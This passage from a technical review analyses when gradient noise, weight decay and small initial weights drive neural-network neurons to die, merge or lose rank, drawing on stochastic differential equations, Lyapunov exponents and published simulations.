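Near zero the density behaves like a power of θ, so the area under it is finite only if the exponent is greater than −1, which means $c^2 < 2\mu$. At higher noise no spread-out steady state exists, and all the probability concentrates at θ = 0. This threshold matches the one in Theorem 4.1.

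The density in the main text of the Chen paper differs from the one derived here, apparently because of a misprint. The coefficient of the logarithm in the printed potential is $2\mu/c^2 - 2$ but should be $\mu - c^2$, so the power of θ in the density is $2/c^2$ times as large as it should be. With μ = 1.5, the printed density has a finite area at every noise level, which would mean that collapse never occurs. The density derived here agrees with the one for $\theta^2$ in the paper's appendix.

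At c = 0.1 the density has a narrow peak almost exactly at the minimum. At c = 1 the density is proportional to $\theta e^{-\theta^2}$, and the peak has moved inwards to about 0.71. The peak is at $\sqrt{\mu - c^2}$, so it reaches zero when $c = \sqrt\mu \approx 1.22$, well below the collapse threshold of $c = \sqrt{2\mu} \approx 1.73$. Between these two values the weight is most likely to be near zero but repeatedly moves away from it. The average of $\theta^2$ is $\mu - c^2/2$, which falls steadily as the noise grows and reaches zero at the collapse threshold.

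Simulations confirm this. Chen and colleagues ran 50 paths at each of c = 0.1, 1 and 2.5, for 10,000 steps of size 0.0025, from random starting points with a standard deviation of 2. The paths gathered around the two minima at c = 0.1, spread out with a bias towards zero at c = 1, and collapsed to zero at c = 2.5. The noise therefore pulled in weights that started far from the invariant set, whereas Theorem 4.1 covers only weights that are already close to it.

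They also ran 10,000 paths at each of 50 noise levels between 0 and 3 and counted how many ended within $10^{-15}$ of zero. The fraction jumped sharply around the predicted threshold. Just above the threshold, collapse is slow. At c = 1.8, the logarithm of the weight falls by only 0.12 per unit of time, so a typical path needs nearly 290 units to get within $10^{-15}$ of zero, and the longest simulations covered 200. In runs of finite length, the transition therefore appears at a slightly higher noise level than the true one.

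### One neuron trained on noisy labels

The smallest network with an invariant set of this kind is a single neuron with one input and one output, $f(x) = w_2\,\sigma(w_1x)$. Chen and colleagues trained it, in theory, on $n$ examples with squared loss and label noise of variance ζ². They proved that the dead neuron $w_1 = w_2 = 0$ is attractive if

$$\frac{\sigma'(0)\,\eta\,\zeta^2}{2} \;>\; \frac{\left|\sum_i x_iy_i\right|}{\sum_i x_i^2},$$

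where σ is smooth, σ(0) = 0 and σ'(0) is its (positive) slope at zero. The right-hand side is the signal in the data. It is the size of the slope of the best straight line through the origin, ignoring its sign.

The proof reduces the two-weight problem to two separate one-weight problems. Close to zero, the push on $w_1$ is proportional to $w_2$ and the push on $w_2$ is proportional to $w_1$, with the same coefficient. The sum $w_1 + w_2$ and the difference $w_1 - w_2$ are therefore each pushed in proportion to their own value, with opposite signs. Their drift rates are $\pm\sigma'(0)\,\overline{xy}$, and both have noise strength $c^2 = \eta\zeta^2\sigma'(0)^2\,\overline{x^2}$, where bars denote averages over the data. When $\sigma'(0)\,\overline{xy}$ is positive, the data pull the difference to zero and push the sum away from zero. The neuron dies if the noise also pulls the sum to zero.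 Substituting the sum's drift rate and noise strength into $\mu < c^2/2$ gives the theorem.

The drift is proportional to the slope σ'(0) and $c^2$ is proportional to its square, so collapse is harder when the activation has a smaller slope at zero. Collapse takes twice as much noise with GELU, whose slope at zero is ½, as with tanh, whose slope is 1.

The simulation used 32 points with $y$ equal to $x$ plus a small error, so the signal is about 1 and, with σ'(0) = 1, the threshold is at ηζ² ≈ 2. It ran 1,000 neurons at each noise level and measured the fraction whose weights were within 0.01 of the origin. This fraction rose abruptly at the threshold the theorem predicts. Unlike the paths in the double well, these neurons started very close to zero, with weights of about 0.001, so the experiment tested only whether noise keeps a small neuron small, not whether it can pull a neuron's weights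 back to zero after they have grown.

For a strong signal, ηζ² = 2 at η = 0.1 means label errors with a standard deviation of about 4.5, which is large compared with labels of size 1. For a signal a hundred times weaker, a standard deviation of 0.45 is enough. The theorem uses the noise strength for a batch of one example, and averaging over larger batches weakens it. This model therefore predicts that noise removes only neurons with little to learn, unless the learning rate is very high. Neurons in real layers have many more weights, and the one-direction condition does not carry over to them unchanged.

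### What the diffusion approximation can miss

Chen and colleagues proved their theorems for the stochastic differential equation and left discrete SGD to future work. In 2026, Ramachandran and Sra still developed their theory in continuous time and ran their experiments on ordinary SGD. The equation's steps have the same mean and variance as SGD's, but as the learning rate η goes to zero, the noise disappears and SGD approaches gradient flow rather than this equation.

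The equation is usually justified as a first-order weak approximation of SGD. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) defines this to mean that, over a fixed stretch of training time, the averages of well-behaved functions of the weights differ between the two processes by at most a constant times η. *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* (2022) also describes the classical result as limited to finite time intervals. This guarantee does not cover attraction, because attraction is a claim about all future time and depends on the logarithm of the weight, which is not well behaved at zero.

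Plain gradient flow, like the stochastic equation, is a first-order approximation of SGD, according to results reviewed in *Towards Continuous-Time Approximations for Stochastic Gradient Descent without Replacement* (2025). Gradient flow leaves a local maximum, while the stochastic equation may collapse onto it. Because the same guarantee covers both, we can't use it to determine which one describes collapse correctly.

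For a single weight direction, the exact condition of Ziyin and colleagues determines whether the weight is pulled to zero. The table uses the opening example, with batch curvatures of −5 and 4, and gives the change in a typical weight at each step.

| Learning rate η | Factors | Change in the mean | Typical change, exact | Typical change, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.1 and 0.92 | +1% | +0.6% | +0.6% |
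| 0.1 | 1.5 and 0.6 | +5% | −5.1% | −5.0% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 and 0.2 | +10% | −37% | −26% |
| 0.4 | 3.0 and −0.6 | +20% | +34% | −76% |

The diffusion approximation puts the onset of collapse at η ≈ 0.0494, close to the exact value of 0.05, but it fails at large learning rates. In the diffusion, more noise always means faster collapse, whereas under SGD the weight stops collapsing once η reaches about 0.34, because the steps then overshoot so far that the weight grows.

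(Ziyin and colleagues made a similar comparison, but their continuous-time threshold is about half what it should be for small $a$. They took the point where the density becomes infinite at zero as the start of collapse. As in the double well, that happens at half the value of $c^2$ at which the area becomes infinite.)

Continuous models in general handle overshooting poorly. On a parabola of curvature $k$, SGD with a learning rate between $1/k$ and $2/k$ jumps across the minimum at every step and still converges. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) identifies this range as the one where the continuous approximation fails. More refined equations have the same problem because they are expansions in the learning rate times the curvature, and *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) notes that these break down when that product is about one. It proposes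 equations for the mean and covariance of the weights that retain the finite step size. In the opening example, the mean and variance both grow, so they would not reveal the collapse on their own.

*Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) cites direct comparisons of training paths in which SGD and the equation may diverge when the ratio of learning rate to batch size is large, which is also where the theory predicts the most collapse. However, *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) reports simulations of a stochastic equation that qualitatively matched SGD in training loss, test loss and the sparsity of the learned features. The simulation used steps a tenth as long as SGD's, and its noise level was tuned separately for each setting to match the SGD run. The results therefore support the equation as a description of SGD more than as a way to predict a threshold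 in advance.

The theory also assumes independent draws, whereas most training code shuffles the data and uses each example once per pass. For a single weight and batches of one example, this difference matters less than it might seem. Each pass applies every factor once, and the order doesn't affect the product, so the weight shrinks by the same proportion each pass. In the opening example, with one example of each kind, it shrinks by 10% per pass with no randomness. The spread in curvature between examples drives the collapse, and random sampling is one way for that spread to act.

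Rare examples cause a different kind of error. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, studied what happens when a new task rewards separating two ReLU neurons that earlier training made almost parallel. Only inputs that activate one neuron but not the other push them apart. If the angle between the neurons is δ, these inputs are a fraction δ/π of the total, or about one in 31,000 when δ is 0.0001. Gradient flow averages over all inputs, so the push is always present and separates the neurons. SGD provides no such push until it samples one of these inputs, and meanwhile weight decay brings the neurons closer together, which makes these inputs rarer still.

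Zhao and colleagues proved that, after enough earlier training, SGD stays stuck with high probability for a time that grows exponentially in 1/η. In a simulation with η = 0.001 and batches of 16, full-batch gradient descent separated the neurons, but four SGD runs from the same starting point never drew a useful input. Theorem 4.1 assumes a smooth loss and smooth noise, so it does not cover this case. The average curvature predicts escape, and the curvature on a typical single input predicts that the neurons stay together at any learning rate, but neither prediction holds in general. In the simulations, recovery depended mainly on $b\delta/\eta$, which is proportional to the expected number of useful inputs that SGD draws before the neurons merge.

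## Whole neurons: when noise attracts and when it repels

A neuron with 100 inputs and 10 outputs dies only if all 111 of its parameters go to zero together. The condition for a single direction is not enough to determine whether this happens, because noise can also move a vector of many weights at right angles to its current direction, which it can't do to a single weight.

All of a neuron's weights together form one vector, whose length here is taken to be 1. If noise raises or lowers the length by 10% with equal chance, the logarithm of the length falls by about 0.005 per step on average. If noise instead moves the vector by 0.1 at right angles to itself, the length becomes $\sqrt{1.01}$ and its logarithm rises by about 0.005. Noise in one direction at right angles to the vector therefore cancels the shrinking effect of equally strong noise along it.

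Let $r$ be the length of a vector of $k$ weights, with drift rate $\mu$ and noise strength $c$. If one random factor scales all the weights, $\log r$ drifts at $\mu - c^2/2$, as for a single weight.

Now suppose that noise proportional to the length hits $k$ perpendicular directions independently, each with strength $c$. One direction lies along the vector and contributes $-c^2/2$. The other $k-1$ are sideways and contribute $+c^2/2$ each, so

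$$d\log r = \left(\mu + \frac{c^2(k-2)}{2}\right)dt + c\,dB.$$

With two weights the noise has no average effect, and with more than two it pushes outward. For the neuron with 111 weights, the outward push is $54.5c^2$, so the neuron could collapse only if the loss or weight decay pulled inward more strongly. Ramachandran and Sra state the same limit. In their analysis, noise of equal strength in $k$ directions can trap the weights by itself only if $k < 2(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ sets how strong a form of trapping they require. Because $\alpha$ is positive, this is possible only for $k=1$.

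### A condition that covers every direction

Theorem 4.2 of Chen and colleagues gives a condition for any number of directions. Let $A$ be a flat invariant set, such as the set where one neuron is dead, and let $D$ be the diffusion matrix, the many-weight version of $D(\theta)$. Write $D_\perp$ for the part of $D$ at right angles to $A$, and $\operatorname{Tr} D_\perp$ for the total noise over all those directions. If the loss and the noise are smooth enough, $A$ is attractive when there is some δ > 0 such that

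$$\nabla_n^2\left(n^\top D n\right) > \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \nabla_n^2\left(L - \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr} D_\perp + (1-\delta)\, n^\top D n\right) > 0$$

at every point of $A$ and for every unit vector $n$ perpendicular to it. Here $\nabla_n^2$ is the second derivative in the direction $n$.

The first inequality requires some noise along $n$ as the weights leave the set in that direction. In the second, the curvature of the loss favours collapse, half of the total noise opposes it, and the noise along $n$ favours it at almost full weight. Noise therefore helps only if more than half of it acts along the line that leads back to the set. With a single direction, all of the noise acts along that line, and the theorem reduces to the earlier condition. Substituting the two noise shapes above recovers their two thresholds.

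The proof tracks the distance from the set, raised to the power δ. Under the condition, this quantity does not rise on average near the set, so a path that starts at distance $d$ reaches a larger distance $K$, still near the set, with probability at most $(d/K)^\delta$. This bound can be weak when δ is small. With δ = 0.1, $d$ must be at least ten billion times smaller than $K$ for the bound to be 10% or less.

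The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Suppose each of $k$ weights has an independent random factor, so that the noise on a weight is proportional to that weight alone. Every weight then follows the one-direction equation, and all of them go to zero if μ is below $c^2/2$. But when the weights are all the same size, only a fraction $1/k$ of the noise acts along the vector, and the theorem guarantees collapse only for μ below $c^2(1/k - 1/2)$, a bound that is never positive for $k \geq 2$.

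The theorem also does not directly cover the single neuron $f(x) = w_2\sigma(w_1x)$. When $w_2 = 0$ and $w_1 \neq 0$, label noise moves only $w_2$, so the noise has no component toward or away from the origin and the first inequality fails. Chen and colleagues treated the sum and difference of the two weights separately to prove that this neuron can collapse. They left a necessary condition to future work.

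### A dead neuron as a product of random matrices

The noise that reaches a real neuron does not have to take any of these idealised forms. Its shape follows from the gradients. Let $w$ hold a neuron's incoming weights and bias, with a 1 appended to the input $x$ for the bias, and let $a$ hold its outgoing weights. Near zero, the neuron's output is about $s\,(w \cdot x)$, where $s = \sigma'(0)$. If $g$ is the error signal that backpropagation returns to the next layer, one SGD step on one example is

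$$\begin{pmatrix} w \\ a \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \left( I - \eta s \begin{pmatrix} 0 & x g^\top \\ g x^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix} \right) \begin{pmatrix} w \\ a \end{pmatrix}.$$

As in the neuron with one input and one output, the incoming and outgoing weights change in proportion to each other. The update matrix for a single example stretches one direction by a factor of $1 + \kappa$, shrinks another by $1 - \kappa$, where $\kappa = \eta s |x||g|$, and leaves the rest unchanged. A larger batch uses the average of these matrices. If every example had the same two directions, the problem would split into two one-weight problems. In general, the direction one batch shrinks partly overlaps with the direction the next one stretches.

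For a simple test case, suppose that there is nothing to learn. The error signals have mean zero and are independent of the inputs, the components of $x$ are uncorrelated with mean square 1, and those of $g$ are uncorrelated with variance ζ². With $p$ incoming weights (counting the bias) and $q$ outgoing ones, the mean squared length of a step is $\eta^2s^2\zeta^2(p|a|^2 + q|w|^2)$. The part of the step along the weight vector has variance $4\eta^2s^2\zeta^2|w|^2|a|^2/r^2$, which is at most $\eta^2s^2\zeta^2r^2$. For small learning rates, the logarithm of the length therefore rises on average by at least

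$$\eta^2 s^2 \zeta^2\left(\frac{m}{2} - 1\right)$$

per step, where $m$ is the smaller of $p$ and $q$. This is positive once both are at least three. (With one outgoing weight, the same calculation gives an outward push from four incoming weights up.) So this kind of noise drives a neuron away from zero even when the data contain no signal for it to learn. With $p = q = 1$ and equal weights, the expression is negative, in agreement with the collapse of the scalar neuron.

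When the matrices have no such simple structure, the Lyapunov exponent determines whether the weights move toward the set or away from it. This exponent is the average change per step in the logarithm of the distance from the set over a very long run, for the starting direction that grows fastest. A theorem by Furstenberg and Kesten, which plays the role of the law of large numbers for a single weight, guarantees that the growth rate of the matrix product settles to the same number in almost every run. Ziyin and colleagues used it to show that, when the exponent is not zero, the linearised dynamics converge to the saddle from every starting point if and only if the exponent is negative. They call this "probabilistic stability", meaning that the probability of being farther than any fixed distance from the saddle goes to zero.

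The theorem is about the linearised dynamics. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) reviews a version of the theorem for full SGD near a regular global minimum. In that version, a negative exponent guarantees local stability and a positive one rules it out. It does not cover saddles, and the review adds that the exponent is hard to use for concrete networks.

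There is no general formula, because the logarithm of a matrix product is not the sum of the logarithms. Ziyin and colleagues give a sufficient condition based on the largest curvature in each batch, but it should use the smallest, which corresponds to the direction that a step stretches most. Their more useful shortcut is to assume that all the batch matrices act along the same perpendicular directions, which gives a separate one-dimensional problem for each direction.

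They also estimated the exponent directly in a system with two weights. The average curvature was 0.1 in one direction and −0.1 in the other, and each step added a random symmetric matrix. The exponent was positive at small learning rates, negative in a middle range and positive again at very large ones. The number of weights matters because, for small η, noise of this kind changes the average logarithm of the length by $(k-3)\eta^2$ per step when there are $k$ weights. The noise therefore pulls inward with two weights, has no average effect with three, and pushes outward with more.

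### Learning, dying and learning the wrong sign

For a neuron with one input and one output, the exponents have exact formulas. The sum $w_1 + w_2$ and the difference $w_1 - w_2$ evolve separately near zero, so the exact condition for a single weight applies to each. If the sum grows and the difference shrinks, the two weights end up with the same sign and the neuron learns a positive slope. Ziyin and colleagues studied data in which the product $xy$ takes one of two values with equal chance. Their formulas give all five of their phases in turn as the learning rate rises when the values are 1 and −0.5, the batch size is one and the activation has slope 1 at zero.

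| Learning rate η | Difference | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Shrinks, also in mean square | Grows | Correct sign |
| 0.8 to 1 | Shrinks, but its mean square grows | Grows | Correct sign |
| 1 to 1.56 | Shrinks | Shrinks | Dead neuron |
| 1.56 to 2.56 | Grows | Shrinks | Wrong sign |
| Above 2.56 | Grows | Grows | Unstable |

The average of $xy$ is 0.25, so full-batch gradient descent with a small learning rate would always learn the positive slope. Collapse happens here in a middle range of learning rates, and the learning rates at which a neuron dies never overlap with those at which the difference converges in mean square.

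With Gaussian inputs and noisy labels, the boundaries between phases looked fractal for a dataset of 100 points and became smooth as the dataset grew. The wrong-sign phase seemed to disappear for large datasets. Larger batches made collapse more difficult, as the theory predicts.

Ziyin and colleagues then tested whether SGD moves to a dead neuron from an actual minimum. They trained one neuron with the swish activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, on 100 points whose labels were mostly noise. The loss has a sharp minimum, where the largest curvature is 7.7, and a flatter one, where it is 3.0. As the learning rate rose, SGD went from both minima to the dead neuron, and at still higher rates it diverged. The usual analysis, which tracks mean squares, predicts instead that SGD leaves the sharp minimum for the flat one. Moving from the flat minimum to the dead neuron reduced the error on new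 data, because at the flat minimum the neuron had mostly fitted noise.

Larger networks gave similar results, though one experiment used data that favoured collapse. Ziyin and colleagues trained a linear network with 50 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 50 outputs on examples in which only one input coordinate was nonzero and the label noise fell on the same coordinate. With such data, when the weights are near zero, each matched pair of incoming and outgoing weights has its own random factor. The one-direction shortcut is then almost exact, and it predicted the learning rates at which the rank fell.

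A second experiment used 200 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and 200 outputs, with Gaussian noise spread over all coordinates. By the calculation above, such noise pushes individual neurons away from zero. Yet in both a linear and a tanh network, the rank of the trained weights fell at high noise, roughly where the one-direction formula predicts the boundary. Training with Adam gave low rank in similar regions.

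The two results are compatible, because a layer can lose rank without any neuron dying. In a linear network with one hidden layer, each SGD step multiplies every hidden neuron's weight vector by the same matrix. Long products of random matrices stretch a few directions far more than the rest, so the weight vectors line up with those directions even if no neuron's vector becomes short. This is probably what happened in the linear case, though Ziyin and colleagues did not test it. If so, the agreement with the one-direction formula is weaker evidence for its mechanism than it seems.

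They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps with batches of 32 and randomly corrupted labels. The rank of the trained network changed abruptly across a boundary in learning rate and noise level, and larger batches raised the rank. Ordinary networks start close to the point where all weights are zero, which Ziyin and colleagues proved to be either a local minimum or a saddle with vanishing noise. These runs therefore mainly show whether SGD escapes a collapsed state at the start of training, and are weaker evidence on whether noise can pull a trained network into one.

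### Two neurons that merge

Chen and colleagues trained a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output on Gaussian data, using gradient descent with label noise. The weights of the two neurons became identical during training. Raising the learning rate or the noise made the neurons merge faster, but above a threshold in either one they no longer merged.

The same linearisation suggests why the two neurons can merge here. Moving them apart by equal and opposite amounts leaves the network's output unchanged to first order, so the push on the gap between them is proportional to the network's error, as it is for a dead neuron. Once the network fits the data, the average error is close to zero and the average push almost vanishes, but label noise still causes random pushes. This corresponds to μ near zero in the one-direction condition, where any amount of noise is enough. The gap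 also has only two components, the differences in incoming and outgoing weights, and one random error drives both.

Chen and colleagues didn't explain the upper threshold. The likely cause is overshooting, which also stops a single weight from collapsing at large learning rates. The simulation cannot show what happens to neurons with many inputs and outputs. The gap between two such neurons has as many components as each neuron has parameters, and noise spread evenly over those components would push the neurons apart.

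### The shape of real gradient noise

Noise favours collapse when a single random factor dominates the changes to all of a neuron's weights, or when separate factors act on separate weights or matched pairs of weights. It opposes collapse when large weights keep passing noise to small ones in many directions. Real inputs and errors are seldom spread evenly across directions, which favours collapse. For example, suppose a neuron's incoming weights lie along the strongest direction of its inputs, and its outgoing weights have equal length and lie along the strongest direction of the errors. If inputs and errors are independent, noise pulls the neuron toward collapse as long as each of these directions carries more than half of the total mean square. This holds only while the weights stay aligned with those directions.

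Measuring the noise takes a lot of computation, because the covariance matrix for a layer with a million weights has a trillion entries. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that earlier work estimated the full covariance only in a network with several hundred parameters, to extract its leading directions.

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, measured the noise covariance for individual layers of larger networks. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, about 20 directions dominated the noise, and they largely coincided with the directions in which the loss curves most. Among the 100 directions of highest curvature, the average correlation between the noise in different directions was about 0.066, compared with roughly 0.2 after a random rotation of the covariance.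 The curvature of the loss on a single example had one dominant direction.

The noise is therefore very uneven, which rules out the worst case for collapse, but 20 directions are still many more than one. These measurements also concern steep directions late in training, near a minimum, whereas collapse depends on the noise across an invariant set, in directions where the loss may be flat or curve downward. The curvature matrix of one example around a dead neuron also has no single dominant direction, because it always has two nonzero curvatures of equal size and opposite sign.

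The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) also describes the noise as strongly uneven and dependent on the current weights. It adds that studies of deep networks often find heavy tails, meaning very large deviations are much more common than under a normal distribution. The diffusion equation assumes normal noise, so heavy tails could shift its thresholds. The Lyapunov exponent is less sensitive to them because taking logarithms reduces the influence of rare large steps.

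Ramachandran and Sra measured the noise between pairs of neurons in a small Transformer trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic. The variance of this noise fell almost exactly in proportion to the squared distance between the neurons, as the theory of invariant sets requires. But the noise contributed less than a hundredth as much as the average push, even with dropout, which raised the noise variance 31- to 46-fold. Sampling noise was unusually weak because the batches of 128 came from only 202 training examples. The gradient alone pushed the neurons apart at 89 to 95% of the checkpoints, and weight decay supplied the inward pull.

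## Weight decay and small initial weights also shrink networks

In the Transformer that Ramachandran and Sra measured, weight decay pulled neurons together and gradient noise had little effect. Weight decay can shrink a network without any noise, and so can starting from very small weights, so either could explain why a trained network is effectively smaller than its parameter count suggests.

### Decay and noise add up

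In the one-direction model, weight decay of strength λ lowers the drift rate from μ to μ − λ:

$$d\theta = (\mu - \lambda)\,\theta\,dt + c\,\theta\,dB.$$

The logarithm of the weight then drifts at $\mu - \lambda - c^2/2$, so zero attracts the weight if

$$\mu < \lambda + \frac{c^2}{2}.$$

Suppose the data push a weight away from zero at rate μ = 0.5. A typical weight then shrinks at the same rate of 0.1 with decay of λ = 0.6 and no noise, with noise of $c^2 = 1.2$ and no decay, or with a mixture of λ = 0.3 and $c^2 = 0.6$. After 200 units of training time, the typical weight is about two billionths of its starting value in all three cases, so you can't tell from its size whether decay, noise or both shrank it.

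The weight's history shows whether decay or noise shrank it. With decay alone, every run follows the same smooth curve. With noise alone, the logarithm of the weight falls by 20 on average over those 200 units of time, with a standard deviation of about 15 between runs, while the mean weight across runs grows. Decay of 0.6 also makes zero a minimum of the penalised loss, so full-batch gradient descent goes there too, whereas with noise alone zero is still a maximum and full-batch gradient descent leaves it.

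Typical weight decay is weak but acts for a long time. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a weight decay of λ = 0.0005, a common setting for image classifiers, a weight that receives no gradient from the data shrinks to 0.7% of its starting value in 100,000 steps. Gradient noise can easily match this. With batches of 128, it shrinks the weight at the same rate if the curvature along that direction has a standard deviation of about 1.1 across examples.

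Weight decay and gradient noise reinforce each other only where the noise also pulls weights toward zero. Where the noise pushes them away from zero, as it does when it is spread evenly over a neuron's many weights, decay has to overcome both the noise and the signal.

### Low rank from small batches and decay

Weight decay gradually erases old updates, and this alone limits the rank of a weight matrix when batches are small. In *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) used this effect to prove a bound on the rank. Each SGD step multiplies a layer's weight matrix by $1-\eta\lambda$ and adds a multiple of the current batch's gradient. After $n$ steps, the matrix is the original scaled by $(1-\eta\lambda)^n$, plus the last $n$ updates, each shrunk according to its age.

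In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column of error signals times a row of inputs, so it has rank one. A batch of $b$ examples contributes rank $b$ at most, and $n$ batches contribute at most $bn$. If the size of the matrix settles down late in training, then the matrix ends up within a fraction ε of its own size from a matrix of rank at most

$$\frac{b\,\log(2/\varepsilon)}{\eta\lambda}.$$

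For a convolutional layer, the bound is larger by a factor equal to the number of image patches the layer processes. The bound does not depend on the network's width or the data.

The bound is loose. For a network 10,000 neurons wide, with batches of 6 and strong decay, it limits the rank to about 7,100 for ε = 0.3. With batches of 128, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 7.7 million, far more than the width of any layer in use. *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) later gave a stronger bound for mini-batch SGD with ordinary weight decay.

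The proof relies on small batches but not on their randomness, so it would also hold if training went through the same batches in a fixed order. It therefore describes a different process from stochastic collapse.

Galanti and colleagues tested the bound's qualitative predictions by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes and measuring rank as the number of singular values above a thousandth of the largest. The average rank fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay. Without weight decay, batch size had little effect on rank in ResNet-18, multilayer networks or a small vision transformer, so batch noise alone did not produce low rank at these settings. They found that the low-rank bias had only a marginal effect on generalisation.

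### Jumps from high rank to low rank

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, studied deep linear networks on matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries, and found a process that needs both weight decay and random sampling.

The effect of weight decay on small weights depends on depth. Suppose a signal passes through $L$ layers with the same weight $w$ in each. The data gradient increases each weight at a rate of about $g\,w^{L-1}$, where $g$ depends on the error, and decay reduces it at a rate of $\lambda w$. With two layers, both terms are proportional to $w$, so the weight shrinks only if $\lambda$ exceeds $g$. With three layers, the weight shrinks whenever $w$ is below $\lambda/g$, however small $\lambda$ is. A direction that becomes weak enough therefore decays to zero, and the penalised loss has separate local minima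 for different ranks.

Full-batch gradient descent stays at whichever of these minima it reaches, even if its rank is higher than the data require. Wang and Jacot proved that SGD does not. For small enough λ and η, there is a set for each rank $r$ that contains all minima of rank $r$ or less. SGD never leaves this set once inside it, and for $r \geq 1$ it enters the set with probability one from any starting point.

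Decay accounts for SGD never leaving. Random sampling accounts for its arrival. By chance, SGD may draw entries belonging to only $r$ of the matrix's outputs for a long run of $T$ steps. The weights for the other outputs get no push from the data during that time, and decay shrinks them to almost nothing. (The nearly parallel ReLU neurons that depend on rare examples stay together in much the same way.)

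The proof guarantees only that such a jump happens within $T$ steps with probability at least $(r/d)^T$, where $d$ is the smaller dimension of the matrix and $T$ is roughly 1/(ηλ) or longer. Wang and Jacot concede that the wait can be extremely long. The proof also assumes that training examples are drawn independently. If the data were shuffled instead, any jump would have to happen within a single pass through them. Given unlimited time, the process continues to rank one, even if fitting the data requires a higher rank.

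Wang and Jacot's experiments used a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 in two opposite corners, a small number in a third, and the fourth entry missing. If the small number is 0.25, the matrix has rank one when the missing entry is 4. With three layers, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, SGD jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. They also started branches with much lower λ and η from points along the run. Only the branches that started after the jump got the missing entry right.

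When the small number was 0.1, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did. These jumps came far sooner than the guaranteed probability suggests, so SGD probably doesn't need such an extreme run of draws. Still, Wang and Jacot had trouble finding problems that SGD solved and full-batch gradient descent did not, which suggests that sampling makes the difference in only a narrow range of settings.

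### Effective width collapse in very wide networks

Weight decay also causes the shrinkage in the infinitely wide ReLU networks for which Liang and colleagues proved their cap on the number of distinct neurons. They call this "effective width collapse" and describe it as an implicit bias of SGD, but the limit they take removes the batch noise.

Liang and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer and one output, which is the average of the neurons' contributions. Training uses one random example per step, squared loss, weight decay and a small amount of independent Gaussian noise added to every weight. As the width goes to infinity, the learning rate goes to zero, so each neuron takes many tiny steps and the errors from sampling single examples average out. The Gaussian noise is scaled so that it doesn't vanish in this limit, and it ensures that training ends at the same distribution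 of neurons whatever the starting weights. They then let this noise go to zero as well, while keeping weight decay at a fixed positive value.

The reason for the collapse is a balance between each neuron's usefulness and its cost. Let $v$ hold a neuron's incoming weights and bias, let $a$ be its outgoing weight, and let $e_j$ be the network's error on example $j$, the output minus the label. Among neurons that are active on the same set $J$ of examples, the effect of one neuron on the penalised loss is proportional to

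$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(|v|^2 + a^2 - 2a\,q\cdot v\right), \qquad q = -\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_{j\in J} e_j \begin{pmatrix} x_j \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best outgoing weight is $a = q \cdot v$, which leaves $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(|v|^2 - (q\cdot v)^2\right)$. If this is positive, the neuron adds more to the weight penalty than it removes from the error, and it decays to zero. If it is negative, the neuron grows and reduces the errors, which changes $q$. At the end of training, neurons can survive only where the two terms are equal, which happens only in isolated directions, such as where $v$ is parallel to $q$ and $q$ has length one.

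Liang and colleagues bound the number of directions by counting linear dichotomies, the ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups, one of which may be empty. If there are $P$ dichotomies, there are $2P$ activation patterns, because a neuron can be active on either side of the boundary. A neuron that is inactive on every example gets no gradient from the data and decays to zero, so the theorem bounds the number of directions by the remaining $2P - 1$ patterns.

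The cap of 73 for nine points comes from $P = 37$, which counts 36 ways to split the points with a line and one trivial case. With many points in $d$ dimensions, the bound grows roughly like the number of points to the power $d$. A later theorem in the same paper shows that no two surviving directions have the same pattern of active, inactive and exactly borderline examples.

Any positive weight decay strength λ gives the same bound. Stronger decay only makes the learned function flatter. The proof does not cover λ = 0. Weaker decay should take longer to have an effect, since decay acts over a time of about 1/λ.

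The run with 1,000 neurons on nine points, whose clusters agreed within about 0.045 degrees, fits the theorem but does not isolate the cause, because all three possible causes were present. Its learning rate was 0.001 and λ was 0.01, which, in the convention Liang and colleagues use, shrinks an idle weight by a factor of about $e^{40}$ over two million steps. It had no added Gaussian noise, but drawing one example at a time still made the training noisy. Its initial weights were also small, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

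In other runs by Liang and colleagues, increasing the Gaussian noise made the learned function smoother and further from a finite set of neurons. So independent noise on each weight works against collapse here, as it did when Joudaki and colleagues used it to separate cloned neurons.

### Alignment from tiny initial weights

Neurons can also line up at the start of training without gradient noise or weight decay. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, found this in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained by full-batch gradient descent. In one experiment, 200 hidden neurons fitted five points whose labels alternated between 1 and 0. With large initial weights, the network learned a curve with extra bends. As they scaled the same initial weights down, the curve approached straight lines between neighbouring points.

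While all the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero and its errors barely change. With squared loss, the incoming weights $w$ (including the bias) and outgoing weight $a$ of a neuron then follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,D, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = w \cdot D, \qquad D = \frac1n \sum_{k\ \text{active}} y_k x_k,$$

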